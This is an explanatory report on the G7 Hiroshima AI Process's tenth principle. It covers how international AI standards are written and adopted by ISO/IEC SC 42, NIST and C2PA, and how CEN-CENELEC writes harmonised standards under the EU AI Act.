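# Hiroshima Guiding Principle ten: international technical standards for advanced AI

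## What does principle ten ask, and of whom?

The Hiroshima AI Process is a programme of the Group of Seven (G7), a forum in which Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States coordinate policy. The European Union also takes part. The process covers advanced AI systems, the G7's term for the most advanced foundation models (large models that developers can adapt to many tasks) and generative AI systems. The G7 launched it in May 2023 at its summit in Japan, which held the presidency that year, according to the law firm Jones Day's briefing *Draft Principles on Advanced Artificial Intelligence Signal Increased Efforts Toward Global Cooperation* (2023).

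Two G7 texts followed on 30 October 2023. The *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System* contains eleven short principles. The *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* expands each one into more detailed voluntary actions under the same number. In a statement that day, G7 leaders (2023) welcomed both texts, pledged to review and update them as necessary, and called on developers to commit to the Code of Conduct.

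The heading of principle ten is "Advance the development of and, where appropriate, adoption of international technical standards", with one sentence of explanation below it. What a developer must do to follow the principle depends on what a standard is, who writes it and what makes it international.

### Standards and the bodies that write them

A technical standard is a published document, agreed through a set procedure, that gives requirements, methods or definitions for common use. For example, a laptop can join a Wi-Fi network run by another manufacturer's router because both companies built to the same specifications. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association, writes these specifications, which makes it a standards development organisation (SDO).

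Standards development organizations (SDOs) differ a good deal in who may take part. The UN human rights office (OHCHR) surveys them in *Human rights and technical standard-setting processes for new and emerging digital technologies* (2023). The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) consist of national bodies, one per country, which put forward experts for the committees. An AI developer that wants to influence an ISO standard therefore usually starts with its national body. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a UN agency with states as its core members, though companies can join its study groups with limited rights. The Internet Engineering Task Force lets anyone participate.

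Standards are normally voluntary, although a company that ignores one may find it hard to compete. OHCHR adds that states sometimes make a standard compulsory, especially for safety, or accept conformity with it as evidence of lawful behaviour.

Standards appeal to governments largely because laws can refer to them. A legislature that wants developers to test their models properly can write the test procedure into the statute, or it can state the aim and refer to a standard for the procedure. *AI governance and standards* (2025), a policy paper from the International Chamber of Commerce, favours referring to a standard because governments then avoid writing national technical requirements that raise the cost of selling into their market. The paper adds that standards bodies review their documents regularly, and that countries with quite different laws can refer to the same one. ISO also argues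 in a policy brief that standards turn high-level principles into concrete steps and give regulators detailed specifications to draw on.

Both organisations have a stake in the answer, since the ICC represents business and ISO publishes standards. The ICC does concede that standards cannot extend regulation or replace governments, that they often arise from the needs of developers and deployers more than those of regulators, and that writing them tends to be slow compared with the pace of AI. OHCHR's objection is more fundamental. When a law leaves it to an SDO to specify what the law requires, decisions that affect people's rights can pass to an unelected body, which raises questions of democratic legitimacy. The case for standards seems stronger on questions such as how to measure whether a watermark survives compression than on how much risk the public should bear.

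### The wording of the principle

The G7 asks organisations to help develop international standards and to use them "where appropriate", a condition that applies only to their use. It does not appoint anyone to judge what is appropriate, so in practice each organisation decides for itself. A company could send engineers to a standards committee for years, conclude that the finished standard does not suit its models, and still fairly claim to have followed the principle. The condition also has a sensible reading, because a standard written for one kind of system may be useless for another.

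The explanatory sentence widens the subject from standards to "best practices", which need no set procedure behind them. An industry group or a single company can recommend one without consulting anybody. This makes the principle easier to follow while formal standards are still missing, and also harder to violate.

Watermarking is the only technology the sentence mentions. A watermark is a signal that a developer embeds in generated content so that software can detect it later. Principle seven already covers watermarks and other provenance mechanisms, which show where content came from. But under principle seven, each organisation should try to offer a tool that lets users check whether content came from its own system. Someone who doesn't know which system made a suspicious photograph would have to try one company's tool after another. A shared standard developed under principle ten could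 let a single tool read many companies' watermarks.

The sentence ends with working with SDOs. It does not specify membership, a number of experts or a budget.

The title of the guiding principles refers to organisations that develop advanced AI systems, which may come from academia, civil society, the private sector or the public sector, according to the preamble. The preamble also extends the principles to "all AI actors, when and as applicable", from design through to use. BSA, the software industry's trade association, objected in its *Comments on the Group of Seven Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles* (2023), sent ten days after the principles were published, that the G7 had not defined "advanced AI systems". It asked the G7 to confine the term to the most capable models with a high risk of harm. The text sets no threshold of size, computing power or capability, so a developer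 near the boundary has to work out on its own whether the principles cover it.

### What the Code of Conduct adds

Action ten of the Code of Conduct repeats the principle and applies it to specific work. The G7 encourages organisations to contribute to and use standards, and to work with standards development organisations, when they develop testing methodologies, content authentication and provenance mechanisms, cybersecurity policies, public reporting "and other measures".

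Each of these has its own action elsewhere in the Code. Action one, for example, covers testing before and after release, including red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Under action three, developers publish the results. Neither action prescribes a method, so two developers can red-team their models and publish the results, and a reader may still be unable to tell which model did better because the developers tried different attacks and counted successes differently. A common testing standard would address that, and a common reporting format would make the published documents easier to compare.

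In action ten, the G7 also encourages organisations to develop interoperable international standards and frameworks that help users distinguish AI-generated content from other content. Principle ten doesn't mention this. "Interoperable" here means that different companies' techniques should work together. This is the most concrete goal in either text, since one could in theory check whether such a standard exists and whether companies use it.

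Action ten is weakly worded, however, saying throughout that organisations "are encouraged" to act. Elsewhere the Code uses "should", and in actions one and eight even "commit". Action four, on sharing information, says organisations "should" establish or join mechanisms to develop and, where appropriate, adopt "shared standards" for safety, security and trustworthiness. Those standards need not be international or involve a standards development organisation. Taken literally, the Code's wording is therefore slightly firmer on standards that developers share among themselves, for example through an industry group, than on international ones, though this may be an accident of drafting.

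### From the draft to the final text

Three weeks before publication, the draft of principle ten ended with organisations working with "international SDOs". The final text omits "international" and has "Standards Development Organizations (SDOs)". The earlier phrase appears in the G7's *International Draft Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI systems*, of which Japan's Cabinet Office has a copy, and in another G7 draft, *International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI systems*, whose wording differs a little elsewhere.

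The deletion brings in national and regional bodies. Under the draft, a developer working with its national standards institute, or with CEN and CENELEC, the European bodies that write harmonised standards for the EU's AI law, could not be sure that this work counted, but under the final text it clearly does. The broader wording also fits how ISO and IEC operate, since companies reach their committees through national bodies. The standards must still be international, because the G7 kept "international" before "technical standards". Work on a purely European or American standard therefore satisfies the part of the principle about SDOs but not the part about standards. Neither version explains the change.

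Otherwise, principle ten hardly changed, except that the editors removed a stray second "where appropriate" from the heading. Principle seven, on provenance, changed more, gaining the qualifier "where technically feasible", as did principle eleven, which lost a reference to audits of training data.

The consultation on the draft was short. G7 representatives agreed the draft on 9 October at a meeting in Kyoto, according to *広島AIプロセスの検討状況と今後の進め方* (2023), a timetable from the Global Strategy Bureau (国際戦略局) of Japan's communications ministry. The European Commission gave respondents one week from 13 October. Jones Day reports that the US patent office and the Departments of State and Commerce also sought comments. Japan's consultation ran from 24 October to 5 November, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened Consultation on International Draft Guiding Principles*, so it closed six days after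 the final text came out. Under the Japanese timetable, those responses would feed into later guidelines for all AI actors.

### What makes a standard international

Neither the principles nor the Code of Conduct names a standards development organisation or a particular standard, or defines "international", so readers have supplied their own interpretations. BSA, which strongly supported principle ten, cited ISO as its example of an international standards organisation.

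Trade law has a more developed account of which standards count as international. Under the World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement on technical barriers to trade, governments should generally base their technical rules on relevant international standards, so that product rules do not become a hidden form of protectionism. In November 2000 the committee in charge of the agreement adopted six criteria for deciding which standards qualify, reprinted in a compilation of its decisions (WTO, 2017).

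| Criterion | What it means for a standards body |
|---|---|
| Transparency | Announce new work early, allow time for written comments, publish the finished standard promptly |
| Openness | Admit relevant bodies from at least all WTO members without discrimination, at every stage from proposal to vote |
| Impartiality and consensus | Favour no supplier, country or region, and try to reconcile conflicting arguments |
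| Effectiveness and relevance | Respond to regulatory, market and scientific needs, and where possible set a level of performance instead of a design |
| Coherence | Avoid duplicating or overlapping with the work of other international bodies |
| Development dimension | Look for tangible ways to help developing countries take part |

Popularity is not on the list, so a specification that a handful of companies wrote in private would fail on openness even if the whole world used it. The preference for performance over design matters for a fast-moving technology. A standard that sets how reliably a detector must recognise a watermark can outlast several generations of watermarking methods, while one that prescribes a particular algorithm may be outdated within a year or two.

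People disagree about which bodies meet the criteria. OHCHR reports the criticism that the WTO's concept in effect recognises only ISO, IEC and ITU at the international level and excludes most of the organisations whose digital standards the world uses. The IEEE would then not count in its own right, despite the wide use of Wi-Fi. Weiss (2016) argues that under the decision, a standard is international because of the process behind it, whatever the name of the body. He was writing in the magazine of ASTM, an American SDO outside the three, which stands to gain from that reading. The wording does support him, since the decision sets out procedures and does not list approved organisations. The criticism concerns how the concept works in practice, so both views could be right.

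The G7 did not adopt the WTO criteria or refer to them in principle ten. A developer can use them to test whether its standards work is international in a recognised sense, but it can also count work in a closed consortium towards the principle without contradicting its text.

### Voluntary status

The G7 calls the Code of Conduct "voluntary guidance". In the principles it "calls on" organisations to act, but sets no deadline or penalty. It asks organisations to follow the principles while governments develop "more enduring and/or detailed" approaches, and it allows different jurisdictions to implement the principles in their own ways. Its promise of monitoring tools later led to the Reporting Framework, a questionnaire from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

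Shrishak (2023), writing for the Irish Council for Civil Liberties in *ICCL submission on G7 generative AI consultation*, objected that people harmed by an AI system could not rely on the principles to complain to a regulator or go to court. This is true of all eleven principles, but it matters less for principle ten than for, say, the principle about testing, since few people would want to sue a company for not taking part in standards work. Principle ten's legal consequences are more likely to come later, from the standards it promotes. A government can cite a standard in law or a buyer can write it into a contract, and the standard then binds companies that never endorsed the Hiroshima texts.

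This prospect gives developers a reason to take part that has little to do with the G7, but it is also a reason for some unease. OHCHR points out that standards reflect the interests and values of the people who write them, and the ICC acknowledges that some participants use the drafting process to advance their own policy or trade agendas. In principle ten, the G7 invites the companies that build advanced AI systems to help write standards that others may one day use to judge those systems. These companies know the technology best, so leaving them out would produce poor standards. The WTO's impartiality criterion is one safeguard against their dominating the work, but the G7 did not make it a condition.

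The G7's later *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for All AI Actors* extends the request beyond developers. It repeats the heading of principle ten word for word but omits the explanatory sentence, which mentions best practices, watermarking and SDOs, though a footnote links to the original. The eleven principles now apply to all AI actors "when and as relevant and appropriate", and the G7 recognises that only developers can carry out some elements. A twelfth principle, on responsible use, covers digital literacy and sharing information about emerging risks. For a hospital or bank that buys an AI system, principle ten is presumably about adopting standards rather than developing them, which in practice may mean asking the supplier which standards it follows.

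## Which international standards exist for advanced AI, and who writes them?

The main committee for international AI standards is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42), which ISO and IEC created in 2017 under their joint committee for information technology. It covers AI in general and advises other ISO and IEC committees, such as those for medical equipment and machinery, when they deal with AI in their own fields. Its main standards apply to every kind of AI, from credit-scoring programs to large language models. Other bodies also work on AI. Digital Watch's *High-level AI Standards panel* describes a database from ITU, ISO, IEC, IEEE and others that lists over 700 AI standards and technical reports.

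### How SC 42 works

SC 42's members are national bodies, such as the British Standards Institution (BSI) and the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which runs the committee's secretariat. Participating members must vote and contribute to the work, while observing members mainly follow it. ISO counted 31 participating and 16 observing members in December 2020.

In the UK, a company that wants to take part would apply to join BSI's *ART/1*, a committee that follows both SC 42 and its European counterpart. BSI can then appoint one of the company's engineers to an SC 42 working group, where experts write the drafts. Under the rules, these experts act in a personal capacity and do not represent their country, though those whose employers pay for their time presumably keep their employers' interests in mind. Only national bodies vote on the drafts, and each has one vote, so the United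 States, home to several of the leading developers, has the same voting power as Luxembourg.

ISO and IEC set out the procedure in their Directives. The current edition (ISO/IEC, 2026) has applied since 5 October 2026, according to a notice ISO sent to its committees (ISO, 2026).

| Stage | What happens | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Participating members vote, normally over 12 weeks | Two-thirds of those voting agree, and at least five members promise experts (four in a small committee) |
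| Preparatory | A working group writes a draft | Consensus in the group |
| Committee | National bodies comment for 8 to 16 weeks | Consensus among participating members, as judged by the chair |
| Enquiry | All national bodies vote over 12 weeks | Two thresholds, explained below |
| Approval | All national bodies vote on the final text over six weeks | The same two thresholds |
| Publication | ISO and IEC correct errors and publish within six weeks | |

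A committee can skip the committee stage if its experts already agree, and it can skip the approval vote if the draft passes the enquiry stage without technical changes. ISO and IEC automatically cancel a project that has not reached the approval stage within 36 months, although a committee can get one extension of up to a year.

Consensus means that no important group of stakeholders maintains its opposition on a substantial issue, even if agreement is not unanimous. The committee's leadership decides whether the committee has reached consensus.

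A draft passes a formal vote if at least two-thirds of the votes from participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. Suppose that 30 participating members vote on a draft standard for red-teaming, with 21 in favour and 9 against, and that no observing member votes. The draft meets the first threshold with 70% in favour, but it fails because 30% of the votes are against, which is more than a quarter.

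Abstentions do not count, and neither do negative votes without technical comments, so a country that wants to block a standard must give technical reasons. If two of the nine opponents had given none, the result would be 21 to 7, and the draft would pass with exactly a quarter of the votes against it. Observing members can also help a draft pass, because the second threshold covers everyone's votes. If six of them voted in favour, the original nine negative votes would be a quarter of 36. When only participating members vote, the two-thirds rule makes no difference, since a draft with at most a quarter against it has at least three-quarters in favour.

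A failed vote does not have to end the project. The chair can circulate a revised draft, return the draft to the committee stage or propose it as a Technical Specification, a less demanding type of document. The committee can also cancel the project.

### What the main standards require

SC 42 had published six standards by December 2020. The reseller iTeh now lists 45 in its catalogue *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42*. Five of them matter most for principle ten, and all five are available in published form as of late 2026.

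| Standard | Published | Content |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989 | 2022 | Terms and concepts |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | 2023 | Guidance on managing AI risks |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | 2023 | Requirements for an AI management system |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | 2025 | Guidance on assessing an AI system's impact on people and society |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | 2025 | Requirements for bodies that certify organisations against 42001 |

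ISO/IEC 22989 defines terms for use in other standards and in communication between people with different backgrounds, as NorwAI's *ISO/IEC standardization of AI* explains. It sets no requirements for developers. Shared definitions are useful because two test standards are hard to combine if they define "robustness" differently.

ISO/IEC 23894 adapts ISO 31000, ISO's general standard on risk management, to AI. It guides an organisation through identifying risks, judging how serious they are, deciding what to do about them and checking the results. ISO/IEC 42005 covers how to assess an AI system's impact on the people it may affect, including when to carry out an assessment, whom to involve and what to record, including foreseeable misuse. Both documents give guidance, so an organisation cannot be certified against them as it can against ISO/IEC 42001.

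ISO/IEC 42001 is a management system standard, so it governs how an organisation runs its processes. Management has to adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and impacts, carry out internal audits and correct what goes wrong. An outside certification body can then audit the organisation and issue a certificate.

Clause 6.1.2 requires the organisation to define a process for assessing AI risks that gives consistent and comparable results when repeated. The organisation must estimate the likelihood and consequences of each risk, compare the result with its risk criteria, and keep records. But it sets those criteria itself, so certified organisations can accept very different levels of risk. For example, two developers might both test whether their models can carry out cyberattacks. One withholds a model that succeeds in 1% of attempts, while the other tolerates a 20% success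 rate. Both could pass the audit if each set its limit through a suitable process and kept to it, because the auditor examines the process and does not need to test either model.

A certificate still gives a customer some information, since a company with no procedure for assessing risks should not get one. Its scope also matters, because an organisation can choose which activities its management system covers. The focus on processes is one reason 42001 does not provide what the EU's AI law requires.

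ISO/IEC 42006 adds AI-specific rules to the general standard for certification bodies, such as what auditors must know and how much time an audit needs. Without these rules, a certification body could compete by sending fewer auditors for fewer days, and certificates from different bodies would be difficult to compare.

None of this is a test for an advanced AI system. ISO/IEC 22989 came out a few months before ChatGPT, and SC 42 has since started work on an amendment on generative AI. It is also developing a series on testing AI, numbered 42119, whose planned parts include red-teaming and the quality of text generators. Those parts come closer to the testing methodologies in action ten of the Code of Conduct.

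### NIST and the change in US policy

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, does measurement research and publishes guidance that standards committees and companies can adopt. It has no vote in SC 42, where ANSI represents the United States.

The best-known example is NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, a voluntary guide from January 2023 that divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST added a profile for generative AI in July 2024 and published a concept note for one on critical infrastructure in April 2026. The framework is a national document, not an international standard, but it covers much of the same ground as ISO/IEC 23894. It is free to download.

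The US government also has a plan for its work on international AI standards, which the Department of Commerce wrote with the State Department and other agencies. It covers preparatory research, the development and adoption of standards, and broader participation. The July 2024 version incorporated responses to 57 public comments on a draft. *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (Dunietz, Latonero and Roberts, 2025) made only minor editorial changes to that version, so the written plan stayed largely the same after the change of president in January 2025.

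Other parts of US policy changed more. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary announced plans to turn NIST's US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to NIST (2025). In July the White House used its AI Action Plan to instruct NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), according to a notice above the framework's online text. NIST is still revising it. NIST also renamed a consortium that began in 2024, with about 200 industry partners, to support safe and trustworthy AI. The consortium will now focus on innovation and adoption, according to The National (2026).

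On 29 September 2026, an executive order replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, reports that some experts find the new term more aspirational than accurate. It also conflicts with the vocabulary of ISO/IEC 22989, so American experts will presumably have to keep using "artificial intelligence" in SC 42.

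The new centre's tasks show the change more clearly than its name does. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it is to help industry develop voluntary standards, guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and ensure "U.S. dominance of international SI standards". The aim of dominance is in tension with the WTO's criterion of impartiality, under which an international standard should favour no country. But it need not violate that criterion, because the United States has a single vote in SC 42 and can dominate only by persuading others, mostly by bringing good drafts and enough experts.

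Since March 2025, NIST has been running a pilot of "zero drafts", in which it collects comments from anyone interested, writes a detailed proposal and submits it to a standards development organization, which can change the text or turn it down. NIST reports that the pilot covers two topics so far. One draft, released for comment in July 2026, lists what developers should or could publish about their models and datasets. The other, on testing and evaluation, is still an outline, and NIST intends it as a general framework that leaves out specific test methods.

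More recent work concerns AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, such as writing code or buying goods. In February 2026 NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* set out a programme to support industry-led standards, US leadership in international standards bodies, open-source protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. Identity matters because a shop that receives an order from an agent needs to know whose agent it is and how much it may spend. Booth (2026) addresses this problem in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, the second in a series of posts for NIST.

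In November 2026 the centre also published a draft on measuring "uplift", or how much an AI system improves a person's ability to do something, such as planning a cyberattack. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments on the draft by a February 2027 deadline. The agent work and the uplift draft both deal with advanced AI systems much more directly than 42001 does, but neither is an international standard. A developer that contributes to them can plausibly say it is helping with best practices under principle ten. Whether it is also helping with international standards depends on what NIST later takes to an SDO.

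### Watermarks and signed metadata

NIST listed techniques for labelling synthetic content, including watermarking, as a possible topic for a zero draft, but did not choose it for the pilot. The most advanced standards work on provenance is happening elsewhere and deals more with signed metadata than with the watermarks that principle ten mentions.

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose founders include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, publishes a specification for metadata that records where a file came from. A camera or image generator that follows the specification attaches this metadata when it produces a file. The metadata includes a hash, a short code computed from the content. The device or service then signs the metadata with a secret cryptographic key. Anyone can check the signature and compute the hash again. If somebody has altered the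 picture, the two hashes will differ.

A watermark, by contrast, is in the content itself. An image generator can change many pixels very slightly, and a language model can use certain words a little more often than it otherwise would. People don't notice the pattern, but a detector built to look for it can find it statistically.

Signed metadata is easy to lose, because a screenshot does not copy it and many websites strip it from uploaded files. A picture that has lost its metadata looks like one that never had any, so missing metadata proves nothing about where a picture came from. A valid signature shows who signed the file and that nobody has changed it since, but somebody could point a signing camera at a screen and get a genuine signature on a photograph of a fake.

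Watermarks often survive a screenshot, but heavy compression, cropping or paraphrasing can weaken them until the detector finds nothing. A short text may also contain too few words for a reliable result. People who run an openly available model on their own computers can often switch the watermark off, and a forger may try to copy a watermark onto a real photograph to discredit it. Combining watermarks with signed records helps to some extent. The C2PA specification allows a watermark that points to the signed record, so software can find the record again after a website has removed it.

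Signed metadata is closer to becoming an international standard. In 2025 ISO and IEC published the first part of JPEG Trust, ISO/IEC 21617-1, which builds on C2PA's work. C2PA has also submitted its own specification to ISO as project 22144, which had reached the committee stage by 2025. SC 29, the committee for coding pictures and sound, developed JPEG Trust and exchanges documents with SC 42. Another part of JPEG Trust is meant to cover watermarking.

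Watermarks are harder to standardise than signatures because a public watermark detector helps attackers, who can keep editing a picture until the detector stops responding. C2PA can publish its method for checking signatures without helping forgers, since they still lack the secret key. A watermark standard could avoid this problem by specifying only how to measure robustness, but users would still have no single tool for detecting many companies' watermarks.

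### Speed and the cost of taking part

People who advise NIST on standards have repeatedly told it that AI standards need to appear quickly and need a wider range of expertise than standards committees usually have. Bringing in that expertise makes it harder to produce standards quickly, because more participants tend to have more disagreements.

The Directives partly support the complaint about speed. The default periods for comments and votes add up to 38 weeks, not counting drafting, and a project may take three years. A developer can release several generations of models in that time. ISO and IEC do have faster options. When the market urgently needs one, a committee can issue a Publicly Available Specification after an eight-week vote by simple majority, and it can adopt a document that an outside organisation has already published. The faster process produces weaker agreement, and ISO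 and IEC allow competing specifications on the same subject. SC 42 also holds workshops with developers and researchers, which ISO/IEC JTC 1 reports have led to several new projects.

For frontier models, the objection about delay seems right for testing methods but much less so for management systems. A procedure for assigning responsibility and recording risks, as in 42001, should remain usable when models change. But a test of whether a model can help someone attack a power grid may be out of date before the second vote, because newer models can do things the experts did not think to test for. It might be sensible to put the general requirements in a full standard and the specific tests in documents that committees can replace every year.

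Civil society groups can take part in SC 42, but the cost of doing so is harder to fix with procedure. The liaison organisations that ISO lists for the committee include Consumers International and the European Trade Union Confederation, which can appoint experts and propose new standards. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law takes part in working groups. None of them has a vote, but the larger obstacle is probably the cost of attending years of meetings. A large developer can employ someone to attend, while for a small charity the same salary may be most of its budget for AI. Volunteers face a strict rule in the Directives, under which an expert appointed by a national body can lose her place through inactivity and must then wait a year to return to the group. ISO also charges for the text of many of its standards, including 42001.

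The standards bodies ISO, IEC and ITU responded to some of this in the Seoul Statement, issued on 2 December 2025 at a summit in South Korea. They committed to considering the social side of AI when they develop standards, improving understanding of how standards affect human rights, building a stronger and more inclusive community, and working with companies and governments on training. In ISO's *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit* (2025), Seizo Onoe, who heads ITU's standards bureau, calls standards "technical tools to uphold the principles we want to live by", and if he is right, it matters who can afford to help write them.

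The statement does little to answer the objections. The full text, in ITU's *Outcome of the International AI Standards Summit 2025* (2026), offers participants no funding, sets no targets or dates, and does not mention speed. It also describes the existing process as inclusive, which is the point in dispute. About 270 people from 49 countries attended the summit by personal invitation, according to Tech.eu's *The Seoul Statement paves the way for European AI standards* (2025). Civil society had some representation through GNI (2025), a network of companies and civil society groups concerned with human rights online, which attended and found the contacts useful. But influencing a standard requires taking part in the working group month after month, and the three organisations do not promise in the statement to pay for that.

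## Why does the EU write its own AI standards?

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets strict requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure. The Act states what these systems must achieve, for example that a person can oversee them effectively, but leaves much of the technical detail to harmonised standards. These are European standards that recognised SDOs write at the European Commission's request to support an EU law. Once the Commission has cited a harmonised standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, a company that follows it gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities presume that the company meets the legal requirements the standard covers. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, an authority that disagrees must prove its case.

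An ISO standard has no legal effect under the EU's AI Act by itself, but the EU can give it one by adopting it as a European standard. Although the Commission says it prefers to rely on international standards, it asked for new European standards on AI because it did not think the existing international ones matched the Act.

### From request to legal effect

The European Commission starts the process with a formal request, which the standards bodies can decline. It first asked CEN and CENELEC for AI standards in May 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the Act, and replaced the request in June 2025 to match the final law. The new request, *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), lists ten subjects: risk management, data quality, logging, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity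 assessment (checking that a system meets the Act's requirements).

JTC 21, a joint committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, writes the drafts. Experts join it through their national standards bodies, much as they join SC 42. In February 2026 the European Commission told the European Ombudswoman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that seven Commission officials attend as non-voting observers. They explain the Act to the experts and point out problems, but do not write the text. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and criticised their level of technical detail and how the standards fitted together.

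A finished draft goes to public enquiry, in which anyone can comment through a national body. The national bodies then vote formally, and CEN and CENELEC ratify the result. CEN's members come from 34 countries, including the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Türkiye, and its rules oblige them to adopt each European standard unchanged as a national standard. BSI, the UK's member, therefore has to adopt standards written for an EU law that has never been part of British law.

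After publication, the Commission checks the standard against the Act and its own request. Among other things, it checks whether the wording leaves room for arbitrary choices and whether other people could reproduce the tests. If the standard passes, the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, and the presumption of conformity begins only then. Member states and the European Parliament can object later, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

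This check partly answers OHCHR's concern about unelected bodies deciding what a law requires, since a public authority makes the final decision on whether a standard gets legal force. But the Commission says it is not allowed to interfere with a standard's technical content as long as the standard follows EU law.

### When an international standard is good enough

The Vienna Agreement between CEN and ISO allows Europe to refer to an international standard or adopt it in full, so that the two organisations do not both write the same document. In many industries, the harmonised standard is therefore an ISO standard with a European cover page.

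For AI, the Commission's 2025 request added the condition that CEN and CENELEC should not base a harmonised standard on an ISO or IEC standard unless they can ensure that it is compatible with the Act's purpose and approach. The international standard's definitions, objectives and obligations must be consistent with the Act, and it must fit "Union values and principles". Definitions are easy to check, but the requirement about values is much vaguer and gives the Commission considerable room to reject an international standard.

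JTC 21 applied this in EN 18286, the European standard on quality management. The enquiry draft, listed in a reseller's catalogue as CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), takes its definitions of "inference", "prediction" and "training" from SC 42's vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC 22989, and its definitions of "AI system", "provider" and "serious incident" from the Act. The experts used international wording for technical concepts and legal wording for terms that determine who has which duties.

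This division seems reasonable, because a company could follow a standard that defined "provider" differently from the Act and still break the law. The WTO's agreement on technical barriers to trade also allows for such cases by letting governments depart from an international standard that would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim. The burden falls mainly on companies that sell in several markets and have to follow two sets of documents.

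### A hiring tool with an ISO certificate

Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to have a quality management system. If a company sells software that ranks job applicants, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for its AI management system does not give it a presumption of conformity with this requirement. The Commission examined whether ISO/IEC 42001 could cover Article 17 and ruled it unsuitable, because the standard and the Act use "risk" in different senses and the management systems they require have different purposes.

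ISO's management system standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, which can be good or bad. The draft of EN 18286 defines it as the probability and severity of harm, including interference with people's fundamental rights. For example, a company's hiring software might give lower scores to applicants with career breaks, which would put many mothers at a disadvantage. ISO/IEC 42001 requires the company to assess the effect on applicants but lets it set the criteria for judging the result. Under EN 18286, the discrimination counts as harm regardless of its effect on the company's objectives, and the company has to work towards the level of protection in the AI Act.

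The two approaches also define quality differently. In ISO 9001, ISO's general quality standard, quality includes what customers expect. The customers here are employers, who may be satisfied with software that discriminates. JTC 21 defined quality in EN 18286 as compliance with the Act, so the same software would be of poor quality even if every employer were satisfied with it.

EN 18286 requires work that a 42001 auditor might not look for. The company has to identify every legal requirement that applies to its software and write a strategy for meeting each one. It also needs procedures for monitoring the software after sale, controlling changes and suppliers, and reporting serious incidents, including breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. An annex describes how to consult the people affected, in this case job applicants.

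The certificate is still useful. Annex D of the draft matches its clauses with those of ISO/IEC 42001, so the company can probably reuse much of its existing work on responsibilities, record-keeping and internal audits. Annex ZA links the draft's clauses to the Act's requirements, and that link determines how far the presumption of conformity extends. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) connects the standard mainly with Article 17.

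The presumption therefore covers how the company manages quality, but not the software's training data, its accuracy or the employer's ability to overrule it, which Articles 9 to 15 of the Act govern. Until the Commission cites standards for those requirements, the company has to show compliance in another way, for example with a different standard or its own technical solution. The Act lets the company carry out the conformity assessment for hiring software itself, so it may have paid an outside auditor, which the law does not require, for a certificate with no legal effect in the EU.

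### Delays and the postponed deadline

CEN sent out the draft of EN 18286 for public enquiry in October 2025. The formal vote closed on 11 June 2026, and the standard came out that summer. In October 2026 the Commission cited it through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, almost three and a half years after the Commission's first request.

EN 18286 was the first of the requested standards to appear. When CEN and CENELEC announced it, they said standards on risk management, cybersecurity and logging were still to come. The risk management standard, prEN 18228 ("pr" marks a draft), matters most for the others because it supplies EN 18286's definitions of harm, risk and severity. prEN 18228 was only a working draft when EN 18286 went to enquiry.

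The Commission's timetable was unrealistic by 2025. CEN and CENELEC had reported significant delays in September 2024, and the Commission acknowledged that the subject was technically complex and new. Yet the replacement request, dated 23 June 2025, set a deadline of 31 August, ten weeks later, even though no draft had reached public enquiry. Part of the delay arose because the experts had started work before the Act was final, and the law changed while they were working.

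In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC took what they called exceptional measures, described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). JTC 21 was to set up a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would see each text for final comments before the public enquiry. If the enquiry result was positive, the draft could skip the formal vote. The aim was to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. EN 18286, which was further along, went through a formal vote anyway.

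Skipping the vote means that a standard could be published with faults the committee already knows about. National bodies still vote on the draft during the enquiry, but the boards decided that comments from that stage would go into the next version. If the Commission cited the faulty standard, a company that followed it would still enjoy the presumption of conformity. The Commission can refuse to cite such a standard, but it would be under pressure to cite it because it has itself complained about the delays. The small drafting group also favours people who were already attending, and they tend to be those whose employers can pay for it.

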